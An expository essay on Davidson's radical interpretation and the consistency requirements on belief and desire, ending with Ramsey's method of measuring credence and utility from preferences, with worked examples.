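# Consistency requirements on beliefs and desires, and how a theory of interpretation is tested against behaviour

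## The problem of telling what someone believes and wants from what they do

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, which nobody can observe directly. The evidence is what people do and say, so anyone who states what someone believes and wants is applying a theory to that evidence. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have worked on such theories since the 1920s, asking what conditions beliefs and desires must meet, how far they can be inferred from a person's choices, and when a set of observations counts against an account of somebody's mind.

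If a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out, the obvious explanation is that she thinks it will rain. This explanation assumes that she also wants to stay dry, since someone who expected rain and enjoyed getting soaked would leave the umbrella behind. It also assumes that she believes umbrellas keep rain off, which people rarely mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the same analysis of flipping a light switch. A desire to have the light on and a belief that the switch will turn it on together explain the act, although most explanations mention only one of the two.

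An act depends on both what someone believes and what she wants, so an onlooker can explain the same act by different combinations of the two. Suppose he learns that the woman thinks rain unlikely. He can keep his explanation by supposing that she minds getting wet a great deal today, perhaps because she is wearing suede shoes. If he learns instead that getting wet hardly bothers her, he can suppose that she is nearly certain of rain. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose work is at the centre of this subject, made the general point that a choice is the product of how much the agent values the possible consequences and how likely the agent thinks they are. The onlooker therefore cannot work out both from a single act.

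A *propositional attitude* is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. Its *content* is what the attitude is about, given by the sentence after "that", so "she believes that it will rain" and "she fears that it will rain" report two attitudes with the same content. An *ascription* is a claim that a given agent has a given attitude. An agent's *credence* in a proposition, which many writers call subjective probability, is her degree of belief in it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Fahrenheit temperature, so a utility of 40 is meaningful only in comparison with other utilities.

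A *consistency requirement* is a condition on how a person's attitudes must fit together. Two examples are not believing a contradiction and not preferring in a circle (tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, cocoa to tea). With such requirements, an ascription made to explain one act also has implications for others. If the woman took the umbrella because she is nearly sure of rain, and she wants dry laundry, then she should also bring in the washing, however little she cares about her shoes. Without any assumptions about how her attitudes fit together, an onlooker who sees her take the umbrella can't infer whether she will bring in the washing.

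### A theory and the procedure that applies it

Applying a formal theory of belief and desire to a person requires more than the theory itself. The same is true of length. In the theory of length, "longer than" is transitive, so if rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. With some further conditions, including one for rods joined end to end, one can prove that numbers will represent the lengths once somebody has picked a unit. But finding out which of two rods on a table is longer requires a procedure, such as laying them side by side with two ends flush and seeing which one sticks out at the other end. The procedure supplies an *empirical interpretation* of the theory, a rule that fixes which observable events count as instances of the theory's terms.

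An observation can conflict with the theory only when the theory is combined with a measurement procedure. Suppose that rod A sticks out past rod B, B past C, and C past A. A physicist will suspect that a rod shrank in the cold between two comparisons, or that the rods were not lined up at the other end, rather than conclude that length is intransitive. If she kept getting such cycles despite every precaution, she would probably decide that the procedure did not measure length.

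Preference has the same structure and is much harder to handle. A theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive. The natural test of whether someone prefers tea to coffee is whether they take the tea when both are on offer. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over cocoa on Tuesday and cocoa over tea on Wednesday. Perhaps their preferences are circular. Perhaps their tastes changed overnight, or Wednesday's tea was cold. Which explanation to accept depends on how strictly we define "the same option" and "the same agent at the same time", and the theory does not settle that.

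Lepore and Ludwig (2004), in *Donald Davidson*, report that Davidson drew two lessons from his early experiments on decision-making. A few formal conditions on simple concepts can define a powerful structure, and that structure has no content about the world until somebody applies it to data. Decades later, in the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) credited the nineteenth-century physicist and psychologist Gustav Fechner with the right idea, which was to propose a solid theory of something mental and then ask how to interpret and test it. In one of Davidson's examples, listeners hear two notes and tune a third to the midpoint. Different listeners settle on roughly the same pitch, and their choices fit a scale for comparing intervals, even though they rely only on hearing and nobody measures the string. So at least some mental magnitudes have a structure that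 one can discover. Extending this approach to belief would take much more, however, because a belief, unlike a heard interval, has content.

Davidson proposes that we use our own sentences to measure the contents of other people's thoughts, much as we use numbers to measure the lengths of sticks. On this view, a person can believe something without having a sentence in mind, just as a stick can be long without having a number attached to it.

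### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

We can often ask the woman with the umbrella what she believes and wants. But her answer helps only someone who knows what her words mean and takes her to be sincere, and both already count as knowledge about her. To see how much of an interpretation the evidence supports, philosophers imagine a case in which nobody starts with such knowledge.

W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher at Harvard, described the first of these cases in *Word and Object* (1960) and called it radical translation. A linguist arrives among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, because that is what she would have said. She tests the guess once she has some idea which words mean yes and no. The man assents when she asks "Gavagai?" in the presence of a rabbit of another colour,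 and dissents when she asks it in the presence of an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine lets the translator use only the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent in circumstances she can observe. She has no dictionary or bilingual helper, and no prior information about what the man believes. Her goal is a manual that pairs his sentences with hers.

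Like Quine's radical translation, Davidson's *radical interpretation* (1973) starts with no knowledge of the agent's language or attitudes. Quine's translator looks for a manual that pairs sentences of two languages, but someone could have such a manual and understand neither language. Davidson's interpreter therefore looks for a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. She also ties the sentences to things in the world, such as rabbits and rain, whereas Quine tied them to the stimulation of the speaker's sense organs.

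Davidson also allows his interpreter to know that a speaker holds a certain sentence true. Holding true is itself an attitude, but Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that he thought this evidence legitimate because one can know that somebody holds a sentence true without knowing which truth she takes it to express. A typical piece of evidence is that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her, and doesn't when it isn't. In later work Davidson took as basic the speaker's preference that one sentence rather than another be true, which also presupposes nothing about what the sentences mean. The interpreter may not use any fact that already includes the content of a particular belief, desire or intention.

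With this evidence, the umbrella problem recurs in another form. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means in her language and partly because of what she believes. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but she starts with neither. She therefore relies on the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter must find the agent largely consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, largely right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two requirements coherence and correspondence. If a speaker standing in the rain holds "Es regnet" true, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what anyone would believe in her place, and guesses that the sentence is true when it is raining. Further utterances may lead the interpreter to revise her guess about the meaning, her assumption about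 the belief, or both.

The name "principle of charity" is slightly misleading, because the principle has little to do with kindness. Quine, who took the phrase from a 1959 paper by Neil Wilson, used it to warn translators that if a translation makes people assert one silly thing after another, the translation is more likely to be at fault than the people are. Davidson asks interpreters to make speakers intelligible more than to agree with them. If a man in a windowless room hears a lawn sprinkler and says that it is raining, the interpreter should credit him with a false belief, because a reasonable person would have drawn the same conclusion. Evidence like this can overturn any particular ascription of belief, but on Davidson's view it cannot overturn the principle, because without the principle an interpreter could not make a first guess.

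The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that radical interpretation is unrealistic. They argued that field linguists do not work this way, that children do not learn their first language this way, and that the radical interpreter ignores a mass of information that linguists have. Davidson granted nearly all of this. He wrote that working interpreters never have enough of the official evidence and always have a great deal of other evidence. He wanted to show that the official evidence would be enough in principle, and to learn from that what makes thought and speech intelligible to others. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about realism, but it depends on the claim that such thin evidence would be enough, for which he offered what he called an informal proof.

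Although the evidence for interpreting a speaker is thin, it includes what in the shared world prompts the speaker's words. Alan Turing left this out of his test for thinking machines, in which an examiner judges from a machine's answers alone whether it can pass for a person. Davidson accepted that the examiner has to judge from outside, but objected that the examiner can observe too little. The answers may show that the machine has a command of grammar, but an examiner who cannot observe what prompts them cannot tell whether the machine means anything by them.

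### Where the idea came from

These thought experiments grew out of the mathematics of betting and choice. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed how to derive both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences without assuming either in advance. Davidson rediscovered such a technique in the 1950s while working at Stanford with Patrick Suppes and J. J. C. McKinsey, and learned only afterwards that Ramsey had already found it. According to Lepore and Ludwig, this led to experimental tests with Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. In the academic year 1958–59 Quine came to Stanford with the manuscript of *Word and Object* and went through it with Davidson, who later said that it changed his life. Radical interpretation combines Ramsey's method of separating credences from utilities with Quine's case of interpreting a stranger. In 1974 David Lewis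 posed the problem again about a man called Karl, asking what all the physical facts about Karl determine about his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Daniel Dennett, who was also influenced by Quine and Davidson, used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

### Evidence for attitudes, or what attitudes are

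On a modest reading of this, the woman's belief about the rain is a state she is in, her behaviour is a symptom of it, and interpretation is our evidence for it. An onlooker might reason perfectly from the symptoms and still be wrong about the belief, just as a good doctor sometimes misdiagnoses a patient.

*Interpretationism* is the stronger thesis that to have attitudes is to be interpretable as having them. This does not require an actual interpreter. A castaway whom nobody ever meets has beliefs, because someone who watched him for long enough could make sense of him. But interpretationism excludes beliefs that even an interpreter with all the relevant evidence would miss. Davidson takes this view. According to Lepore and Ludwig, he held that nothing could be part of meaning if the radical interpreter's evidence could not reveal it, and he treated the assumptions that interpretation needs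 as part of what meaning and belief are. Lewis's question about Karl is of the same kind, since he wanted to know what the physical facts can determine, not merely how somebody might find it out.

Davidson thought that what is inside a person's skin does not fix what their thoughts are about. Two people might be alike in every relevant way inside their skins, yet only one of them might be thinking of our moon, because only that one has the right history of dealings with it. If Davidson is right, a brain scan alone could not reveal the content of a belief. But this does not establish interpretationism. A defender of the modest view can count the history among the facts that make the belief what it is, and still hold that interpretation merely discovers those facts.

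Not every regular response to the world has to be explained in terms of beliefs. Davidson imagines monkeys that give a certain cry when danger threatens, and other monkeys that react to the cry as they would to danger. We can explain this behaviour without ascribing any beliefs to them. If a monkey gives the cry when there is no danger, it looks to us like a mistake, but the monkey has made an error only if it believed there was danger. Without that belief, it has just responded to something that usually accompanies danger but did not this time.

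Two questions remain, and their answers depend partly on which view one takes. The first is why attitudes must be consistent. On the modest view, the consistency requirements could be rough generalisations about people, to which a sufficiently muddled person would be a counterexample. For an interpretationist, they are among the conditions for having attitudes at all. The second question is what would show that an interpretation is wrong. When a choice does not fit the interpretation, the ascribed attitudes may be wrong, the rule for what counts as a choice may be wrong, or the agent may have been irrational.

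## Why the content of attitudes brings consistency requirements

Davidson argued in "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985) that some consistency is a condition of having beliefs at all. If he is right, people do not first acquire beliefs and then make them consistent. His example can be expanded as follows. Suppose we say that a man believes it is about to rain. He wants to stay dry, yet he has no tendency to pick up an umbrella or go indoors. He is sure that whenever it rains it pours, yet he does not expect it to pour. If dark clouds make no difference to him either, and he is cheerfully hanging out his washing, it is hard to see why we should say that he believes it is about to rain.

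His argument has four steps.

1. An attitude's content makes it the particular belief or desire it is. The belief that it is raining differs from the belief that it is Tuesday only in what it is about.
2. Contents stand in logical and evidential relations. "It is about to pour" follows from "it is about to rain" and "if it rains, it pours", and dark clouds are evidence of rain.
3. A state has a certain content only if its dealings with the person's other attitudes, perceptions and actions roughly follow those relations.
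4. So anyone who has attitudes has attitudes that are consistent to a considerable degree.

Most of the controversy is about the claim that the way a state interacts with other states must follow the relations between their contents. Having content does not by itself guarantee this. A notebook can contain "It is raining" on one line and "It is not raining" on the next, and both sentences keep their meaning because the people who use the language supply it. Nobody supplies the meaning of a belief in that way. Davidson thinks it comes from the belief's causal relations to things in the world and from its relations to other attitudes. Without enough of these relations, nothing would make the state a belief about rain.

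Davidson had reached a similar view in *Mental Events* (1970), an essay on whether strict laws connect the mental with the physical, by considering why behaviourist definitions fail. Suppose we try to define believing that there is life on Mars without mental words, by saying that a man believes it if he produces the sound "Yes" when he hears the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" His response shows what he believes only if he understands English, spoke intentionally and took the sounds as a question. Each repair to the definition adds another mental condition. A belief affects behaviour only in combination with other attitudes, so no single piece of behaviour can define it.

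This dependence of each attitude on many others is called the *holism* of the mental. Someone who thinks that a piece of ice is melting must have many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and has something to do with water. If she believed none of these things, we could hardly say that she was thinking about ice.

### Four requirements

The most familiar requirement is that beliefs should be logically consistent. A vain man may believe that he is bald and, because this pains him, collect evidence that he has hair until he also believes that he is not bald. Davidson allows that someone can hold both beliefs. An interpreter can report both without contradicting herself, as long as she does not also deny that he believes he is bald. But Davidson thinks nobody can believe the single proposition "I am bald and I am not bald" while recognising its contradictory form. If the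 man said these words sincerely, we would look for another meaning, perhaps that he was thin on top.

Beliefs should also be in proportion to the evidence. Under Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, we should accept the hypothesis supported by everything we know. Davidson illustrates a lapse with a story about himself. He came home from Princeton University to his row of attached houses, walked through an open door and found his neighbour's wife inside. She offered him a drink, which he thought exceptionally kind of her in his own house. He noticed that the furniture had been moved and that much of it was new, and he credited his wife. He realised he was next door only when he saw that the stairs and the fireplace were on the wrong sides. He thinks his beliefs were irrational only in combination, because by his own standards a person who has to keep inventing strange explanations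 should consider another hypothesis.

Preferences should be transitive. Davidson's example is a tenant choosing among a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers the large to the medium because the extra $200 seems little for the space, and he prefers the medium to the small for the same reason. But an extra $400 for the large over the small seems too much, so he prefers the small to the large. Whichever house he picks, he likes another one better. Davidson imagines arguing with the tenant, who says that he would take the large house if all three were available, and that he prefers the small one to the large only when the medium is not on offer. Davidson admits that he would have trouble explaining why this is irrational.

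The last requirement links attitudes to action. A desire and a belief explain an action only if their contents together imply that there is something desirable about it, under the description we are explaining. Someone who wants to stay healthy and thinks exercise will help can see a point in exercising. Another of Davidson's cases shows why the description matters. He imagines raising his paralysed arm by pulling on a rope with his other arm. If he had thought the rope was tied to a bag of groceries, pulling it would still have raised his arm, but raising his arm would not have been his purpose and would not explain why he pulled.

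This link seems stricter than the other three requirements. Someone can have a few inconsistent beliefs, or one cycle in their preferences, and still have beliefs and preferences. But an act, however foolish, is intentional only if the agent saw something in its favour.

Davidson argues that consistency is not a policy a person can accept or reject, because anyone able to make that decision already has beliefs and intentions, and so already reasons more or less consistently. He recalls that his father, when accused of contradicting himself, would sometimes reply, "I'll contradict myself if I want to." On Davidson's view, his father's contradictions were departures from his own usual way of thinking.

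### Transitive lengths and transitive preferences

Davidson supports the claim that having attitudes requires consistency by comparing this requirement with a condition on length. If rod A seems to stick out past rod B, B past C, and C past A, these appearances conflict with two principles taken together: that "longer than" is transitive, and that a rod which sticks out past another is longer.

We could give up transitivity, but then we could no longer rank anything by length. We could stop counting the rod that sticks out as the longer one, but then it becomes unclear what we meant by "longer". Or we could say that the rods were not rigid. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to insist in advance on any one of these answers. The principles of measurement help determine what it is to be a rigid object with a length. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), he similarly claimed that conditions of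 consistency help determine what the concepts of belief, desire and action apply to.

The comparison between preferences and lengths is inexact. In *Mental Events* Davidson says that lengths cannot be ranked consistently unless transitivity holds without exception, whereas he expects people to have some circular preferences. But we can treat exceptions the same way in both cases. A physicist can attribute one circular set of measurements to error because her other measurements are consistent, and an interpreter can treat one circular set of preferences as a lapse because the person's other preferences are. If every choice a person made belonged to some circle, we would not know which preferences to attribute to them.

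Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, objected that transitivity is a question for experiment, and that psychologists have investigated few matters more thoroughly. If experiments can show that people violate transitivity, it may seem strange to call it a condition of having preferences. But an experimenter who reports a violation has already attributed three preferences to the subject: a over b, b over c and c over a. She can do this only if the subject understood the instructions, wanted the prize and kept track of the options. The experiment therefore relies on a great deal of consistency in the subject to show that one preference is inconsistent with others.

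Suppes would say the same is true in physics, where an experimenter studying particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes of what she sees. This is a good objection to Davidson's view that psychology is a special case, but it barely weakens the comparison with length.

### Pierre and his two cities

Whether someone's beliefs conflict depends on how we state their contents. In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), Saul Kripke described a case in which our usual ways of stating them make a person seem to hold contradictory beliefs. Pierre grows up in France, speaking only French, and concludes from what he hears that London is pretty. He says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating it into French. He does not realise that he is living in the city he had heard about. He denies "London is pretty" but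 still accepts "Londres est jolie".

Kripke relies on two ordinary assumptions: that a person who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it believes what it says, and that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. It follows that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty. He may be an excellent logician, but he cannot discover the conflict by thinking harder, because all he lacks is a fact about geography.

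Pierre's beliefs contradict each other if we state their contents by saying which city they are about, but not if we state them in terms of how he thinks of the city. He takes the place he heard about in France to be different from the place where he lives. The argument from content favours this finer description because it fits the rest of his thinking, which might well include planning a holiday from London to Londres.

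An interpreter could misuse this device to explain away anyone's contradictions. When a man says that his brother is honest and also that his brother is a liar, she could credit him with two ways of thinking of his brother. In Pierre's case, however, we have evidence for the two ways of thinking besides the contradiction itself. If someone tells him that Londres is London, he will at once revise one of his opinions. There is no similar fact for the man with the brother to learn. So we must assign contents to someone's beliefs before we can say that he is inconsistent, but we are not free to assign them however we like.

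### How much inconsistency a mind can contain

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that there is surely an error somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but it would be absurd for her to remove the inconsistency by declaring her book perfect.

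The case is less mysterious when we describe it in terms of credences. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, and she has a credence of 0.99 in each and regards their truth as independent. Her credence that they are all true should be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05, so she should be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains an error. These credences obey the laws of probability. The contradiction appears only when we turn every high credence into a plain belief and require all those beliefs to be true together.

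The preface paradox therefore counts against the demand that all of a person's beliefs be jointly consistent, but not against the argument from content, because the author's credences still respond to logic and evidence in the right way. The paradox also doesn't excuse the vain man. His credences in "I am bald" and "I am not bald" should add up to 1, so if both are 0.9, they break the laws of probability.

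In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak gave another reason for not demanding full consistency: no finite creature could check for it. The standard mechanical test is a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false and so doubles in length with each new proposition. Cherniak pointed out that a computer checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish the table for 138 independent propositions in twenty billion years. His much weaker condition for having beliefs is that a believer would sometimes remove some inconsistencies if they arose among her beliefs, and that she draws some of the sound inferences that would serve her desires.

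This seems right as a minimum, but "some" is very permissive, since someone who corrected one contradiction in ten years would apparently qualify. Davidson gives no threshold either. He denies that there is a definite list of basic principles, and says only that the more flamboyant the irrationality we ascribe to someone, the less clear it is how to describe any of his attitudes. It makes more sense to take the ascribed beliefs one at a time and ask whether each has enough of the relations that would make it a belief about ice, or rain. Requiring that, say, 90 per cent of a person's beliefs be consistent would not help, because nobody knows how to count beliefs. For example, it is unclear whether someone who believes that she has two hands also believes that she has fewer than three, and fewer than four.

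Some cases of irrationality are harder to accommodate than oversight or lack of time. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) Davidson borrows an example from Freud. A man in a park moves a branch from the path to a hedge so that nobody will trip over it. On the tram home he decides that it may be dangerous there too, so he goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man thinks, all things considered, that the trip is not worth the trouble. His act is intentional, since he wants to remove a danger. But he also holds that one ought to do what one judges best overall. His wish to move the branch causes him to ignore this principle, but it is not a reason to reject the principle.

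One person's wish can affect another person's thinking without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your visit, but your reason for coming is to see the flower. Davidson proposes that something similar happens within the mind of the man with the branch. He suggests that this mind has overlapping, partly independent parts, each more consistent than the whole, and that an attitude in one part can influence an attitude in another without being a reason for it.

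This proposal explains little. Davidson draws the boundary between two parts of a mind wherever the relations of reason fail, so saying that the man's mind is divided largely repeats that he ignored his own principle. Davidson grants that we would still want to know how the division arose. Still, the proposal does at least describe a mind with contradictory beliefs without making them unintelligible. But an interpreter cannot keep adding parts to account for every contradiction, because a part containing a single isolated belief would lack the relations that give the belief its content.

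### Whether consistency is part of what belief is

Davidson often argued for consistency in another way, starting from the interpreter. He held that an interpreter cannot make sense of a speaker without finding him largely consistent, so the speaker's beliefs must be largely consistent. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, objects that this argument tells us about the nature of belief only if we already accept that beliefs must be open to interpretation, and he finds no independent support for that in Davidson's work. Someone who regards beliefs as inner representations can agree that people are usually consistent but deny that they have to be. I don't see how an argument that starts from the interpreter can avoid this objection.

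A related point applies to interpretationism. Byrne points out in *Interpretivism* that even if people believe exactly what an ideal interpreter would say they believe, this does not explain what makes it true that someone believes something. This correspondence pairs facts about the believer with facts about the interpreter's judgments without making either more basic, and those judgments are themselves beliefs.

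The argument from content does not mention an interpreter, so neither point refutes it, but it has a similar weakness. Davidson says that relations to other attitudes *identify* a belief. This could mean that we use those relations to tell which belief it is, or that they make it the belief it is. The examples of rain and ice clearly support the first, weaker reading. The stronger reading also requires us to reject rival theories of content. Jerry Fodor, for instance, held that a thought is about ice because it has the right sort of causal connection with ice, whatever else the thinker believes. If so, a thoroughly confused person could still have beliefs about ice. Davidson can reply that a state which ice merely triggers is no more a belief than the monkeys' danger cry in his example. But Fodor had an account of how such states could be mistaken, and philosophers still disagree about whether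 it works.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). They said that even if nobody can have just one belief, it does not follow that a given belief requires any particular others. They also argued that if every connection between beliefs helped to fix their contents, two people who disagreed about anything would share no beliefs. This second argument succeeds against the extreme view that every connection matters. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, quotes Davidson as calling his own holism "mainly a logical constraint", although Malpas himself favours a more far-reaching kind. On the modest version, a belief about ice requires enough beliefs from a loose group, and different people can hold different beliefs from that group. Davidson still needs to explain why some connections count for more than others.

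Young children raise a similar difficulty. Suppes notes that a child produces single words at around 22 months, but learns much earlier, by crawling about, what is and isn't feasible. If every belief needs a large network of others, it is hard to see how the child could acquire any. Suppes also thinks it natural to say that a dog waiting at the door expects its mistress. He is arguing partly against Davidson's further claim that only creatures with language have beliefs. That claim does not follow from the argument from content, which is compatible with beliefs that become more definite as they gain connections. The dog's expectation has a few of the right connections, since it affects where the dog waits and what it does when the door opens, but these may be too few to settle whether the dog expects its mistress or merely whoever brings the food.

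In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich thought that whether we can ascribe beliefs to something depends on how similar it is to us rather than on how rational it is. Psychologists have found many errors that people regularly make. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet we have no trouble saying what these people believe, perhaps because we are tempted to believe it too.

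Stich's objection would refute a requirement of perfect rationality, but Davidson requires only rough standards, and he agrees that they are our own, "there being no others". We understand the mistake about Linda because the people who make it know what a bank teller is and reason about her sensibly in other ways. Stich is more persuasive about creatures whose thinking is orderly but very unlike ours. We might find them unintelligible, but it would be rash to conclude that they had no beliefs.

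Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, in "Against Content Normativity" (2009), criticized the idea that content brings *norms* with it. If being largely consistent is a condition of having beliefs, then every believer already meets it, and nothing follows about what she ought to do. Being unmarried is a condition of being a bachelor, but it does not follow that bachelors ought to stay unmarried. This seems correct, and Davidson came close to conceding it when he said that agents cannot decide whether to accept the basic standards of rationality. He still called them norms because a person who breaks them on some occasion goes against his own best ways of thinking. To show that the person ought not to have done so, Davidson would need a further premise about why those ways are best. An interpreter does not need that premise, only the claim that attitudes largely fit together, so that what she ascribes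 to someone on the evidence of one choice limits what she can ascribe on the evidence of the next.

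## How a pattern of choices can separate belief from desire

The woman who took her umbrella may have been nearly sure of rain, or she may have minded very much about getting wet. Suppose that carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1. If her credence in rain is 0.9 and getting wet would lower her utility by 2, her expected loss from leaving the umbrella behind is 1.8, so she takes it. If her credence is only 0.3 but getting wet would lower her utility by 6, the expected loss is also 1.8, and she still takes it. Suppose she is then offered five pounds and can choose whether to receive it if it rains or if it stays dry. With a credence of 0.9 she will choose rain, and with a credence of 0.3 she will choose dry weather. This choice doesn't depend on how much she minds getting wet, as long as five pounds is worth the same to her in either weather.

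Ramsey's method, set out in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", generalises this idea. It starts from an agent's simple preferences between outcomes and gambles, and relies on a theory of how credences and utilities combine. On this theory, the agent prefers whichever option has the greater *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credence in each. If P stands for her credences and u for her utilities, the gamble "B if p, C if not" has an expected utility of P(p)u(B) + (1 − P(p))u(C).

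An older way to measure belief was to find the worst odds at which someone would bet. Ramsey thought this inexact, partly because an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people like betting and others avoid it. He therefore measured utility first, then credence. He explained few of his steps, and Elliott (2017) reconstructs the reasoning behind them in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*.

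### From preferences to numbers

The interpreter begins by looking for a proposition in which the agent has a credence of exactly one half. Suppose she prefers a theatre ticket (A) to a box of chocolates (B). He picks a proposition E that matters to her only through the prizes, perhaps that a certain drawer contains an even number of pencils. He then offers her a choice between "A if E, B if not" and "B if E, A if not". If she thought E more likely than not, she would want the ticket to depend on E's being true. If she thought it less likely, she would want the opposite. Suppose she is indifferent. Then

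P(E)u(A) + (1 − P(E))u(B) = P(E)u(B) + (1 − P(E))u(A),

which simplifies to (2P(E) − 1)(u(A) − u(B)) = 0. Since she prefers A to B, the second factor is not zero, so P(E) must be one half. The interpreter has worked this out without knowing how much she likes either prize.

Ramsey called a proposition like E *ethically neutral*, though the term has nothing to do with ethics. The condition matters because whether a proposition is true can affect how much the agent values the prizes. Suppose the interpreter used rain instead of pencils, and offered a picnic and a theatre ticket. The agent values the picnic at 10 in dry weather and 8 in wet, and the ticket at 6 in either. She will be indifferent between "picnic if it rains, ticket if not" and the reverse when her credence in rain is two thirds. An interpreter who ignored the effect of rain on the picnic's value would wrongly conclude that her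 credence was one half.

Once he has found E, the interpreter can compare the distances between outcomes. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "A if E, D if not" and "B if E, C if not". The equal credences cancel, which leaves u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), or

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

The step from B to A is therefore as large as the step from D to C. If she swapped the second gamble for the first, she would gain one of these steps if E were true and lose the other if E were false, and she thinks E is as likely to be true as false.

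Comparisons like this are enough to build a utility scale. The interpreter arbitrarily assigns 0 to one outcome and 10 to a better one. An outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as an even gamble between them must have a utility of 5, and one halfway between that and the worse outcome has 2.5. After five halvings, the interpreter could place another outcome between about 2.8 and 3.1, and more halvings would narrow the range.

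He can now measure her credence in any proposition p, including one she cares about, such as that it will rain this afternoon. Let A, B and C now be any three outcomes, except that B includes rain and C includes dry weather. B might be a wet afternoon with a new novel to read, and C a dry one with nothing to do. If she is indifferent between A for certain and "B if p, C if not", then u(A) = P(p)u(B) + (1 − P(p))u(C), and so

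P(p) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If the utilities of A, B and C are 3, 10 and 0, her credence in rain is 3/10, or 0.3. The choice of scale makes no difference. If we double every utility and add 30, they become 36, 50 and 30, and her credence is 6/20, still 0.3. Ramsey then used more complicated gambles to define conditional credences, and argued that credences measured this way obey the laws of probability.

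It is hard to offer someone a wet afternoon. Ramsey imagined that we had the power of the Almighty and could persuade our subject that we had it. Richard Jeffrey objected that this would drastically change her beliefs before we had measured them. Ramsey had made the same complaint about ordinary bets, so the objection should have worried him. Elliott favours Richard Bradley's solution, which is to ask the subject to choose as if the options were available. This removes the need for divine powers, but the evidence then consists of what she says she would choose.

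### What the theorems establish

A *representation theorem* is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by credences and utilities. For Ramsey's gambles it says that if the agent's preferences meet the conditions, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that she likes "B if p, C if not" at least as much as "D if q, F if not" exactly when

P(p)u(B) + (1 − P(p))u(C) ≥ P(q)u(D) + (1 − P(q))u(F).

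Here B must include the truth of p and C its falsity, and likewise for D, F and q, unless the propositions are neutral.

A *uniqueness theorem* shows that if another probability function P′ and utility function u′ also represent her preferences by expected utility, then P′ = P and u′ = ku + m for some numbers k > 0 and m. Her preferences therefore fix her credences completely, and fix her utilities except for the zero and unit of the scale.

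Ramsey did not prove either result in full. He listed eight axioms and stated that they make it possible to measure utility, a claim Elliott calls a conjecture. Ramsey also said that an axiom would guarantee that if E passes the test for one pair of prizes, it passes for every pair, but his list contains no such axiom. Leonard Savage fully proved a similar theorem, from different axioms, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

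Ramsey's neutral propositions are also harder to find than the example of the pencils suggests. He defined them using logical atomism, the doctrine that the world divides into simple facts, any of which could change while all the others stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept it. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that even the proposition that Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs is not neutral for most people, because in some possible worlds they have bet money on it. Elliott answers that Ramsey was comparing worlds alike in every other respect, including who wins any bets, but he agrees that the reliance on atomism is a serious fault.

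We cannot avoid the problem by including E's truth or falsity in the prizes, as we did with rain. The first step requires the interpreter to swap the prizes, and the agent cannot receive a prize that includes the truth of E if E is false. Elliott's own theorems keep Ramsey's order of measurement, with utilities first and credences second, without any problematic appeal to neutral propositions. So this gap in Ramsey's argument does not seem fatal to his method.

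### Consistent preferences and enough options

Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, divided the conditions in such a theorem into rationality axioms, which are about the agent, and structure axioms, which are about the options open to her. Transitivity is a rationality axiom. So is the requirement that the agent like one decision at least as much as another if it turns out at least as well whatever the world is like. Most structure axioms require certain things to exist. Two of Ramsey's axioms, for example, require a neutral proposition with a credence of one half, and an outcome exactly halfway in utility between any two others. The second of these requires infinitely many outcomes, because every new outcome creates new gaps to halve.

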